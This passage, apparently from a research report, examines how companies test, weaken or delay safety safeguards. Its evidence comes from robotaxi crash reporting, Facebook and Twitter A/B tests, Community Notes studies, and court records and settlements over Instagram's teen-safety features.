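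The main weakness of the federal crash reports predates the 2025 change. Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how far their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal data alone, and a fleet that doubles in size may appear to become more dangerous. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers about this. When commenters asked the agency to collect mileage, it replied that the reports are an early warning of possible defects and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation. That is a reasonable way to find individual defects, but it does not help a city decide whether a company's cars are safe enough to operate without restrictions.

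NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses or independent checks of what companies submit. It said that verification would delay reports and add to companies' work, and that it already compares companies' reports with police reports, news coverage and complaints. Companies' reporting has been unreliable at times. Cruise left the dragging out of its 2023 reports, and NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla because the company had reported many crashes months late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it. For most of its first year in Austin, Tesla also withheld the description of every robotaxi crash as confidential business information, according to Electrek, while other companies published theirs. When Tesla released the descriptions, many of the crashes turned out to be other drivers' fault.

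### Cars without a place for a driver

Changes to federal vehicle rules could make the removal of the safety driver permanent. In July 2026, NHTSA allowed Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles without a steering wheel once the company has state and local approval. The agency had also proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals. In October, it proposed removing requirements for other manual controls, according to *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

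There is a good case for these changes, because regulators wrote the old standards for human drivers and an unused steering wheel does not make a car safer. But a safety driver cannot steer a car without manual controls, so California's power to put safety drivers back in the cars would be much less useful. A company could keep some vehicles with controls for safety drivers, as Tesla does with the Cybercabs it runs under supervision, but it could not quickly add controls to a large fleet. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety told the Associated Press that Zoox had not supplied detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely on public roads.

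NHTSA intends to set new requirements for how the cars behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is developing rules in response to incidents on the road. The Office of Management and Budget lists one NHTSA plan to identify the driving skills an automated system needs and test them objectively and repeatably. Such tests could give every company the same condition to meet before it removes the person from the car. But the plan's first step is to ask the public how to assess safety, and NHTSA has already allowed Zoox to omit the steering wheel.

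## Experiments with safety features on social media

Robotaxi records can show when a company removed a safeguard, but they seldom show what would have happened if the company had kept it. Social networks can measure a safeguard's effect by running A/B tests. Some of these tests have become public through research papers and leaks, and they show what a company knew about a safety feature when it decided whether to keep it.

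### How a test can tilt the decision

A platform typically tests a safety feature for a few weeks by comparing users who have it with users who don't. It measures engagement, such as site visits and time spent, and harm, such as complaints about abuse. Managers then decide whether to launch the feature for everyone. If the test measures engagement precisely and harm poorly, they will be able to see a drop in engagement more easily than a reduction in harm.

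Suppose a network shows a scam warning to 1 million users and compares them with another 1 million. Without the warning, users open the app an average of 50 times during the test, with a standard deviation of 50, and one in 10,000 loses money to a scam. The warning cuts the number of victims from 100 to 80 but also reduces visits by 0.5%. At the usual 5% significance level, the test has about a 94% chance of detecting the fall in visits but only a 32% chance of detecting the fall in victims. The test will therefore most likely find a statistically significant drop in visits and no significant reduction in scams.

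Harm is hard to measure as well as rare. A platform logs every visit automatically, but it has to estimate harm from surveys, complaints or software that classifies posts. Some of a safety feature's benefit also reaches people outside the test group. If a warning persuades one user not to share a false story, that user's followers are less likely to see it, whichever group they are in. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that such network effects make it hard for an A/B test to show how many people a false post would have reached.

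A company can reduce the bias against safety features by counting signs of harm that occur more often, or by deciding in advance how many visits it would give up to prevent one loss. It should not ignore the fall in visits, which may mean users find the warning annoying or wrong.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" tests

Facebook surveyed users about whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. A team then trained software to predict which posts users would call bad for the world and to show them less prominently. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes what happened next, based partly on an internal summary.

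In early tests, the software made objectionable posts less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. The team wrote that "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". In a second test, the software demoted more posts, but less strongly. This left a larger number of objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but did not reduce their visits or the time they spent. Facebook approved the second version.

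This is unusually direct evidence for the incentive explanation. Strong demotion costs about as much to run as weak demotion, and the team considered the strong version's results good apart from the lost visits. Facebook adopted a safety measure from these tests, but it was weaker than what the company knew how to build.

The published account does not give the size of either effect, so it is hard to judge whether the compromise was reasonable. Users might also call an accurate report of a disaster "bad for the world", and demoting it would then do some harm. Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne said the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the employees who had talked to the newspaper had no authority over such decisions.

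Accounts differ on why Facebook limited another measure. The company already notified people who had shared false claims about Covid-19, and employees proposed extending these notifications to other misinformation. According to two people familiar with the discussions, policy executives vetoed the idea because they feared it would mostly affect people who shared false stories from right-wing websites. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of reducing harmful content, said the tool had been less effective than hoped. That would be a good reason not to extend it, but if the two people are right, the executives feared a political backlash, which an A/B test would not have measured.

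### The temporary boost for reliable news

In November 2020, a few days after the US presidential election, false claims of voter fraud were spreading on Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, agreed to give more weight to the company's internal scores for the quality of news publishers. CNN, *The New York Times* and NPR became more prominent in people's feeds, and highly partisan pages on the right and left became less prominent. At a staff meeting the week after the election, employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, a Facebook executive, later told reporters that "there has never been a plan to make these permanent".

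That is credible, since Facebook had spent months preparing the change as part of its "break glass" plans for a contested election. The boost was therefore a temporary safeguard, and ending it did not in itself break a promise. But Roose and colleagues mention no condition Facebook had set for ending it, such as a fall in election misinformation. Vanita Gupta, who led a coalition of civil rights groups, worried that Facebook would reverse its election measures while the problems that prompted them remained.

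Facebook later made news in general less prominent. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares reactions to news posts with reactions to posts from 21 other pages, including those of restaurant chains and sports leagues, to separate the algorithm's effect from other trends.

### What the 2020 election experiments found

Ending the boost may have mattered little if feeds have little influence on what people think. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that academics ran with Meta, Facebook's parent company, around the same election. They replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political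 and untrustworthy content, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes, knowledge and polarisation did not measurably change.

In a related experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. These people saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and ended up knowing less about the news, but their attitudes did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the content people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and again found no measurable effect on attitudes.

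These results are a good reason to doubt that one change to a feed will make a country less divided. They are weaker evidence that Facebook lost nothing by ending its election measures, because none of the experiments tested the news boost or the demotion of posts considered "bad for the world". Three months is also a short time to change political views people have held for years, and most of each participant's friends kept their usual feeds. Misinformation can also do harm without changing anyone's attitudes, for instance by sending a voter to the wrong polling place.

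The emergency measures also complicate the results because Facebook introduced them during the experiment, as Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*. The measures reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which Guess and colleagues had used for comparison, so readers could overestimate how well Facebook's normal algorithm limited misinformation. The criticism does not show that attitudes would have changed in a normal period. But it does suggest that the emergency measures reduced misinformation, which makes it harder to argue that Facebook ended them because they did not work.

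### Twitter's prompts

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports on Twitter's test of a milder safeguard, a prompt that asked people to pause before sending an offensive reply in English. The user could send the reply anyway, edit it or delete it. Software classified replies as offensive, and human annotators agreed with it on 95% of a sample. For six weeks in early 2021, Twitter showed the prompt, at most twice a day, to half of 219,052 users who wrote such replies.

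The average user in the group with prompts sent 5.8 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.2 in the other group. The total number of replies did not change significantly. Twitter could measure this harm about as precisely as engagement, because offensive replies were common and software could count them.

People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. In a sample of 100 edited replies, 37 had become less offensive and 3 had become more offensive. In another 18, the writer had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. The software that triggered the prompts was also used to count offensive replies, so disguised words may account for some of the improvement.

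Users cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt, and fewer each time after that. But those in the prompted group also became less likely to write further offensive replies, so the prompt did more than delay those replies. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and the company funded the study.

Twitter began releasing the prompt more widely to English-language users in May 2021. Katsaros and colleagues list Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Pinterest among the platforms that had recently adopted similar features. Both the cost and incentive explanations predict that a prompt will spread if it costs little to run and does not reduce participation.

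Another prompt asked people whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it. Twitter started testing it on Android phones in June 2020 (Fortune, 2020). That September, the company said that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt and that it would introduce the feature worldwide (The Star, *Twitter to prompt users to read an article before they retweet it*, 2020). It also planned to shrink the prompt after a user had seen it once (TechRadar, *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective*). The 40% is hard to interpret without a starting rate, because it could mean a rise from 5% to 7% of articles or from 50% to 70%.

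Twitter dropped a third prompt within months. In autumn 2020 it began encouraging people to add a comment when they shared someone else's post, to make them think about what they were sharing. In December it restored the old design because the change had not worked as intended, according to MacRumors' *Twitter Kills Quote Tweet Prompt, Returns Retweet Action to Original Behavior* (2020). Many of the added comments were only a word long, which supports the justified-removal explanation. Twitter also said total sharing had fallen by 20%, so the incentive explanation fits too.

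It is unclear whether X (formerly Twitter) still shows either of the other two prompts. A company has good reason to announce a successful test, but it can remove a prompt in a routine software update without telling anyone. Public records therefore probably contain more launches than removals.

### How Community Notes spread

Twitter's most widely copied safety pilot began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes correcting or explaining misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm uses past ratings to identify raters who usually disagree, and publishes a note only if enough raters on both sides find it helpful. Twitter introduced the system to the public in October 2022 and now calls it Community Notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) reports that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted or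 piloted similar systems.

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would introduce Community Notes in the United States and stop paying outside organisations to check facts there. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* reports that Meta began testing notes in March and formally introduced them in April. Meta therefore decided to replace fact-checking before testing the replacement on its own platforms, although it could learn from X's experience.

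Under the old programme, Meta could show a post to fewer people if fact-checkers rated it false. Meta's *Community Notes* page states that a note does not affect how widely a post can spread. However, volunteers can add notes to politicians' posts and to opinions, which fact-checkers could not rate. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reviews how this worked in the midterm elections, the first nationwide US vote since Meta ended fact-checking.

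### Speed, coverage and effect

Notes reduce the spread of posts once the notes appear. Slaughter and colleagues followed 6,757 posts on X that received notes in 2023. For each one, they combined similar posts without a published note to estimate what would have happened without the note.

| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
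| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The second column shows much smaller changes because most people had already seen the post when the note appeared. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) used a different method on more recent data and found that notes reduced later spread by 61.2%. An earlier version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), found that the typical note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. Posts with notes took an average of 6.25 hours to receive half of the reposts they got in their first 36 hours. Professional fact-checkers can also take hours or days.

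Notes also seem to persuade readers. In an experiment with claims about homelessness, *Trust the crowd* found that crowdsourced corrections reduced confidence in false claims as much as expert corrections did. But notes do not seem to deter the people they correct from posting misleading content again. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no significant overall change in what corrected users posted later, and the quarter of accounts with the worst records of misleading posts posted 8.3% more misleading content after a correction.

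Coverage is a bigger weakness than persuasion. Chuai and colleagues found that X published only 10.1% of proposed notes, and Meta said in 2025 that it had published 6%. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of published notes later disappeared, and that notes about politics and health were especially likely to do so. The requirement for agreement keeps out partisan notes, but it also blocks accurate ones on divisive subjects. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, cites a study of misleading posts on X that had an accurate proposed note in its opinion *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. Users never saw the note in 74% of those cases.

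Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that among posts the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, 3.0% of those on Instagram and 20.5% of those on X had a note. In October 2026, the rating company NewsGuard found that X's notes had missed 93.1% of the false claims it checked about the US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Both checks covered only claims that professionals had chosen, so they do not count useful notes on other subjects.

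Meta told Mantzarlis that it now labels twice as many posts a day in the United States as it did with fact-checkers. But *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that Meta had published just over 50,000 notes in about a year and a half, while it had put fact-checking labels on 49.3 million pieces of content in the European Union in 2025 alone.

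That comparison exaggerates the difference, because software copied each fact-checker's verdict to matching posts. One note can also appear on several copies of a post, but Meta adds it to copies only if enough volunteers agree, so copying is slower. Comparing how many people saw each kind of correction, and how soon, would be fairer than comparing either set of totals.

### Whether low cost explains the spread

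Community Notes is cheap to adopt. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and Meta built its system on X's published algorithm. AI has further reduced the work of writing notes. Mündges cites a finding that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026.

Rating still depends on people. Arora and colleagues found that volunteers and AI systems submitted 1.59 times as many notes to X in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. The number of ratings stayed about the same, so each note received 35% fewer ratings on average. Human review has the same problem whenever a system grows and its staff does not, although X's raters are unpaid.

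Reusing approved notes could save some of that work. Arora and colleagues examined 340 claims with notes on X and found that at least 140 of the claims also appeared on Bluesky. Their software can match notes to new posts for about $151 per million posts, but about 27% of its matches were wrong, so human checks would add to the cost.

Cost poorly explains why Meta ended fact-checking, since the company had already paid for it at full scale for years. Mantzarlis calls the decision a concession to the Trump administration, while Meta says it does not want to be the arbiter of truth. Incentives may have mattered too, since a label that limits a post's reach reduces engagement more directly than a note does. Meta still pays for fact-checking elsewhere, including in the European Union, where it reports on its labels under a code of conduct. That fits the enforcement explanation, but Meta has also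 kept fact-checkers in countries where the code does not apply.

Facebook's earlier tests are better evidence on whether low cost is enough to get a safety feature adopted. The strong and weak versions of its demotion software were both cheap, and the company chose the weak one, which did not reduce visits. Low cost may allow a safety feature to reach a billion people, but a company can still choose a weaker feature over a cheap one that reduces engagement.

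Meta is testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. It hopes to make them its standard way of adding context to posts, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Volunteers can sign up, but Meta will not publish notes or end fact-checking in a country until it is confident the system works well there. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the Oversight Board has urged Meta to keep fact-checkers alongside notes.

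The Board had earlier advised Meta to leave countries with repressive governments out of the first expansion until it could show that it protects contributors' privacy. The test includes Nicaragua and Venezuela. Meta promised in its reply to the Board, *Community Notes PAO*, to report on any criteria it considers for expansion. Mündges notes that Meta's announcement of the test did not specify how fast notes must appear, how many false claims they must cover, or what result would lead Meta to keep its fact-checkers.

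## Court records and staffing data from social media companies

Meta's announcements give its public reasons for keeping or changing a safety feature. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over the forecasts, test plans and messages its employees wrote at the time, and can make those employees answer questions under oath. Since late 2025, lawsuits over teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook have made much of this material public. Some of it gives managers' reasons for rejecting a feature, which A/B test results from a feed cannot show.

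### Who chooses the evidence

Lawyers select these documents to win a case. Many of the best-known excerpts come from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in which US school districts opposed attempts by Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube to defeat the districts' lawsuits before trial. The districts had to show that important facts were in dispute, not that their own version was correct. The brief often quotes a few words from a long document, so readers cannot tell whether other employees disagreed.

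Testimony from an August 2026 trial in Oakland, California, illustrates the problem. Four states were suing Meta, and their lawyer asked Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, about his team's presentation to the app's leaders. Fogu acknowledged that a slide no longer included a figure showing that teenagers saw 1.5 times as much bullying, suicide, hate, nudity and violence as adults did. When Meta's lawyer questioned him later, he said the figure was on a different slide (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). His first answer alone suggests that the team hid a problem, but his second means the team may only have been editing the presentation.

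Companies also influence what the documents contain. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) describes messages in which employees discussed legal advice to limit the data Mosseri would see because of his "litigation exposure". Mosseri testified that he had not known about the exchange, and that Instagram restricted access to sensitive research on teenagers after a former employee leaked internal documents in 2021. Court records may therefore reveal less about later decisions.

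An allegation is one side's version of events. Testimony is what a witness says under oath, and the other side can challenge it. A finding is what a judge or jury concludes. The Oakland trial ended in a settlement, so it produced no findings about why Meta took years to turn on certain protections for all teenagers.

### Private accounts for teenagers

Only followers the owner has approved can see posts on a private Instagram account. A default that makes teenagers' accounts private costs little to run, so it is a good test of whether a company will adopt a cheap safeguard that reduces use.

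According to the plaintiffs, Meta considered this default for all teenagers in 2019 but rejected it after finding that it would "likely smash engagement". *Senators ask Meta why it waited so long*, from the office of Senator Brian Schatz, repeats the allegation, and five senators asked Meta which teams were involved in the decision. The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a campaign group's summary of the brief, adds that Meta's growth team estimated in 2020 that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year under the default. The news aggregator AllMind reports a further allegation that the default could have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day.

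If these estimates are right, Meta could have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions in the first year for each teenage user it lost. But an unwanted interaction could be anything from spam to an approach by a predator, and these accounts do not explain how Meta made either estimate. They also do not give the total number of teenage users, so it is unclear whether 1.5 million was a large share.

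Meta adopted part of the idea in 2021, when it announced private accounts by default for new users under 16 in the United States and under 18 in some other countries, according to its *Beyond the Headlines* (2026). It encouraged teenagers under 16 who already had public accounts to switch, but did not switch them automatically. The Tech Oversight Project's claim that Meta only began introducing privacy by default in 2024 omits this earlier step.

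A default for new accounts covers more people as time passes. Anyone aged 13 to 15 in September 2024 had been too young to join Instagram when Meta announced the 2021 default, so American users in that group who had given their real age should all have started with private accounts. Between 2021 and 2024, many older teenagers kept public accounts, and teenagers who had claimed to be adults never received the default.

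In September 2024, Meta began placing teenagers on Instagram in Teen Accounts, which are private by default and have other restrictions. It extended them to Facebook and Messenger in 2025. Meta says teenagers in these accounts saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram overnight, though its post gives no figures.

Meta calls the plaintiffs' evidence "cherry-picked quotes" and says it has put teenagers' safety ahead of growth for over a decade. It cites making teenagers' accounts private by default as a decision that could hurt engagement. The two sides therefore agree that this default could reduce use, but disagree about whether Meta delayed it for that reason. Meta also argues that social media helps teenagers find an audience for their art or music, which could be a legitimate reason to hesitate about making their accounts private.

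If the account of the 2019 decision is accurate, it supports the incentive explanation more than explanations based on inertia or cost, because Meta considered a cheap measure and rejected it to protect engagement. Meta eventually accepted the possible loss of users, though. The plaintiffs' excerpts show one reason for the delay, but not how much it mattered compared with other reasons or what changed by 2024.

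### Take a Break

Take a Break reminds people to close Instagram after they have used it for a set time. When Meta launched it in December 2021, users had to turn it on. Mosseri wrote in a blog post that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders in early tests kept them on. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports that the company published the post the day before Mosseri testified to Congress about social media and young people.

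At the Oakland trial, the states introduced an internal document showing that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers were using the feature. Mosseri agreed under oath that parents could not have known use would be so low, and that Meta had never disclosed the figure.

Both percentages can be correct because they have different denominators. Suppose 20 of 1,000 teenagers turn on the reminder and 18 keep it. The retention rate is 90%, but the reminder reaches only 1.8% of teenagers. If Instagram turned it on for all 1,000 and half of them turned it off, retention would fall to 50%, but the reminder would reach 500 teenagers, almost 28 times as many.

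People who turn on a reminder tend to want one, so their retention rate doesn't predict what everyone else would do. Neither percentage measures whether the reminder helps, since a teenager can leave it on for a year and dismiss it every time.

The plaintiffs allege in their brief that the team behind Take a Break wanted to test a version that was on by default for new teenage users, but could not because leaders regarded launching such a feature as a "one-way door". They say leaders thought it would look bad to disable a protection once Meta had introduced it. They also allege that the company planned to disregard versions that caused a material drop in growth, engagement or revenue.

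On this account, Meta prevented a test of a stronger version because removing a successful safeguard later would be embarrassing. A study that counts what happens to tested measures would miss this decision. If other companies make similar decisions, the measures that reach a pilot will tend to be those that managers already expect they can accept, and adoption rates among piloted measures will overstate companies' willingness to use safeguards.

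The brief also cites an internal conclusion that the optional version would affect neither revenue nor time spent on Instagram. A feature that encourages breaks but does not reduce total use probably has little effect, although it could help a small number of users without changing the overall figures.

Witnesses gave different explanations for the low use. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified that the team had argued for turning on the reminder by default for younger teenagers. He said leaders refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he was discussing Take a Break. SBS, using a report by the news agency AFP, connects the refusal to another feature, Quiet Mode, so he may have described two similar decisions,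 or one report may have confused them.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the Take a Break reminder was "designed to fail". He objected that users could dismiss it with a tap, and likened it to an airbag that works only if the driver switches it on before each trip. *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also testified that performance reviews and pay for employees working on user-facing products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent. His experience is useful evidence about how people respond to optional settings and about Meta's incentives, but weaker evidence that the designers of Take a Break intended it to fail.

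Mosseri testified that the reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and that most teenagers did not want them. He said the reminders were one of many safety features and that their early use no longer mattered because Meta had made them the default for teenagers in September 2024. The states' lawyer pointed out that Meta did this after the states sued in 2023. The timing fits the enforcement explanation but does not prove that the lawsuit caused the change.

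The plaintiffs also cite Meta research that most users didn't know about tools like the Take a Break reminder, so low use of the optional setting cannot show that teenagers rejected it. Fogu testified that Instagram knew fewer people would use Take a Break if it was not the default. The share of teenagers who turned it off after 2024 would be better evidence of what they wanted. Mosseri said use had "significantly improved", but making the reminder the default should increase use even if many users dislike it.

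### Other delayed protections

Before Take a Break, Meta already had a tool against overuse that told people how much time they had spent on its platforms. By 2020, employees had found that it counted the time incorrectly. The plaintiffs allege that Meta considered withdrawing the tool but kept it partly to preserve its credibility with mental health organisations. If that is true, Meta kept a faulty safety measure partly for its public value, and whether a company keeps or removes a measure is not reliable evidence of whether it works.

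The plaintiffs say employees had proposed features like Quiet Mode, which silences notifications, since 2017, but Meta launched it only in 2023, as an optional setting. They cite a former employee's testimony that concern about growth and use led to a less protective version. Meta's own research had reportedly found that 43.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week had at least one session between midnight and 4 a.m.

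The published figures for the use of both features vary widely.

| Feature | Reported use | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Take a Break | 0.45% | Cited in the plaintiffs' brief |
| Take a Break | 1.8% of teenagers | Internal document admitted in evidence |
| Quiet Mode | 0.26% of Instagram users | Cited in the plaintiffs' brief |
| Quiet Mode | 8.7% | Internal document shown to jurors |

Some of these differences may come from measuring different users or dates. The gap for Quiet Mode matters because 8.7% would be a substantial minority. Lawyers on either side could choose the figure that helps them, but even the higher figure is far below the rate a default setting would probably achieve.

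Instagram's trial of hidden like counts was closer to an ordinary pilot. In 2019, Mosseri announced that Instagram would test hiding like counts in the United States. According to the plaintiffs, Meta's researchers concluded that the change made people "significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves" and led both teenagers and other users to compare likes less often. The plaintiffs do not say how large either effect was.

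| Protection | First proposed or tested | Default for all teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Private accounts | 2019 (alleged) | 2024 |
| Break reminders | 2021 | 2024 |
| Quiet Mode | 2017 (alleged) | 2024, according to Mosseri's testimony |
| Hidden like counts | 2019 | Required by the 2026 settlement |

These four protections took between three and seven years to become the default or a requirement. They are not a representative sample, because lawyers suing over delayed protections have little reason to discuss the ones that Meta introduced quickly. Meta says, for example, that in 2021 it stopped adults from starting private chats with teenagers they were not connected to.

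### What the 2026 trials decided

Courts have found against Meta in other cases. Earlier in 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards improving teenagers' mental health, according to The Jerusalem Post. Neither outcome establishes why Meta made Take a Break optional in 2021.

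The school districts' allegations have been tested less. Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reports that Meta settled with a Kentucky district in May, a few weeks before the trial was due to start. YouTube, Snap and TikTok had already settled with the district.

The Oakland trial began on 18 August 2026 and was expected to last about six weeks. Jurors were to give an advisory verdict before the judge decided whether Meta was liable. Instead, Meta settled with almost every US state on 26 August, without admitting wrongdoing. The judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that a separate agreement with Texas brings the total to roughly $18 billion.

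The settlement turns several protections into legal requirements in the participating states. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists a default two-hour daily limit for teenagers and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers and silence notifications at night and during school hours. Meta (2026) says it will show teenagers a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use and keep their accounts private by default.

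Most of the settlement's terms last ten years, but Meta has committed to the daily limit and the night block for only five, unless its competitors join. If YouTube and TikTok adopt similar rules, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour, and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. About $5 billion of the payment also depends on Meta's competitors accepting comparable obligations, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

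Meta argues that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. If so, a company that adopts strong limits alone loses users without fully protecting them, much as a cautious developer in a race model falls behind its rivals. This is a reasonable argument for common rules, but it also serves Meta's interests by putting pressure on competitors and justifying weaker limits until they agree. The argument applies less to private accounts, which protect teenagers from strangers on Instagram whatever TikTok does.

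Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, noted that the agreement does not address infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so that a feed never ends. *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that New Mexico's attorney general also criticised the agreement for omitting protections the state had already won at trial.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years and report to the states. The auditor will have access to internal data and staff, and Meta must write a corrective plan if the auditor finds a material weakness. The auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen, a co-founder of the non-profit Integrity Institute, pointed out that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If the auditor discovers that another safety feature reaches few teenagers, parents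 therefore might not find out.

The settlement also bans Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. The states had argued that Meta misled parents by withholding information about features such as Take a Break. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether publishing a true retention rate without the adoption rate broke consumer protection law.

Outside pressure led to stronger legal requirements in this case, but compliance may still be minimal. Jurors in Oakland saw an internal document about regulation containing the sentence "Sometimes we comply in the most minimal or literal way possible." Fogu said he did not remember whether he had written it. One sentence cannot establish how Meta usually behaves, but it is a good reason to check what each protection does as well as whether it exists.

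### Human and automated moderation

Court records contain less about content moderators than about Instagram's features. Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have a strong reason to focus on design. They mention moderation mainly where it supports their account of Meta's priorities.

The Tech Oversight Project reports an allegation that Meta's software automatically deleted posts glorifying self-harm only if its confidence that they broke the rules was at least 94%. A high threshold protects people who post about recovery or ask for help. But posts below it stay up unless a person or another system acts, so the threshold's effect depends on how many of them human moderators review and how quickly. The group also says that Meta did not automatically delete some child sexual abuse material and eating disorder content even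 at "100%" confidence, which would be much harder to justify as protection against mistakes.

More moderators would not solve every problem. Witnesses quoted in the plaintiffs' brief described feeds in which each post was permissible but the combination could harm a teenager, such as a page filled with dieting tips. A person reviewing one post at a time can miss this, just as software can. One witness said that solutions were available but a lack of resources had kept the company from moving as fast as it would have liked.

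The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language. They must also publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate. These reports are better than court records for tracking moderation staff over time, because companies must publish them whether or not the numbers are useful in a lawsuit.

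A fall in the number of moderators would not by itself show that protection had weakened. A company needs fewer moderators if software leaves them fewer posts to check. It may also have moved work to contractors or changed whom it counts as a moderator. The language figures help in part, because a stable total could hide the loss of the only people able to review posts in a small language. To tell whether software had adequately replaced human review, researchers would also need the number of posts people reviewed and the error rates of both human and automated moderation.

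Accuracy figures can mislead in the same way as the retention rate for Take a Break. Suppose users publish 10,000 harmful posts and software removes 2,000 posts, 1,900 of them harmful. The company can truthfully say that 95% of its automated removals were correct, while 8,100 harmful posts remain online. Estimating that number would require a random sample of the posts left up.

Successful appeals also give an incomplete error rate, because many people never appeal and nobody appeals when the software fails to make a decision. An outside check is useful even when a company publishes its own figures. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that a New Mexico judge ordered the payment in October 2026, after a jury found that Meta had deceived users about privacy and content moderation. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*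 reports that the jury identified 26 wilful misstatements, including some about hate speech and misinformation. The finding concerns Meta's public claims and does not measure the accuracy of its moderation.

The Oakland settlement also requires Meta to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours. If reports increase, Meta will need more reviewers or more automation to meet that deadline. An automatic reply could be fast but wrong, so the auditor would have to examine the decisions as well as the response times.

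## Compliance checks on legally required algorithm audits

Meta's auditor has only one company to check, and the settlement clearly applies to it. Audits of hiring software are harder to enforce because thousands of employers may use it, and outsiders usually cannot tell which ones do. Vendors once chose whether to have their tools audited. The candidate-screening company pymetrics, for example, let academics examine its software and published the results with them in 2021. Late that year, New York City enacted Local Law 144, which made such audits compulsory, and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

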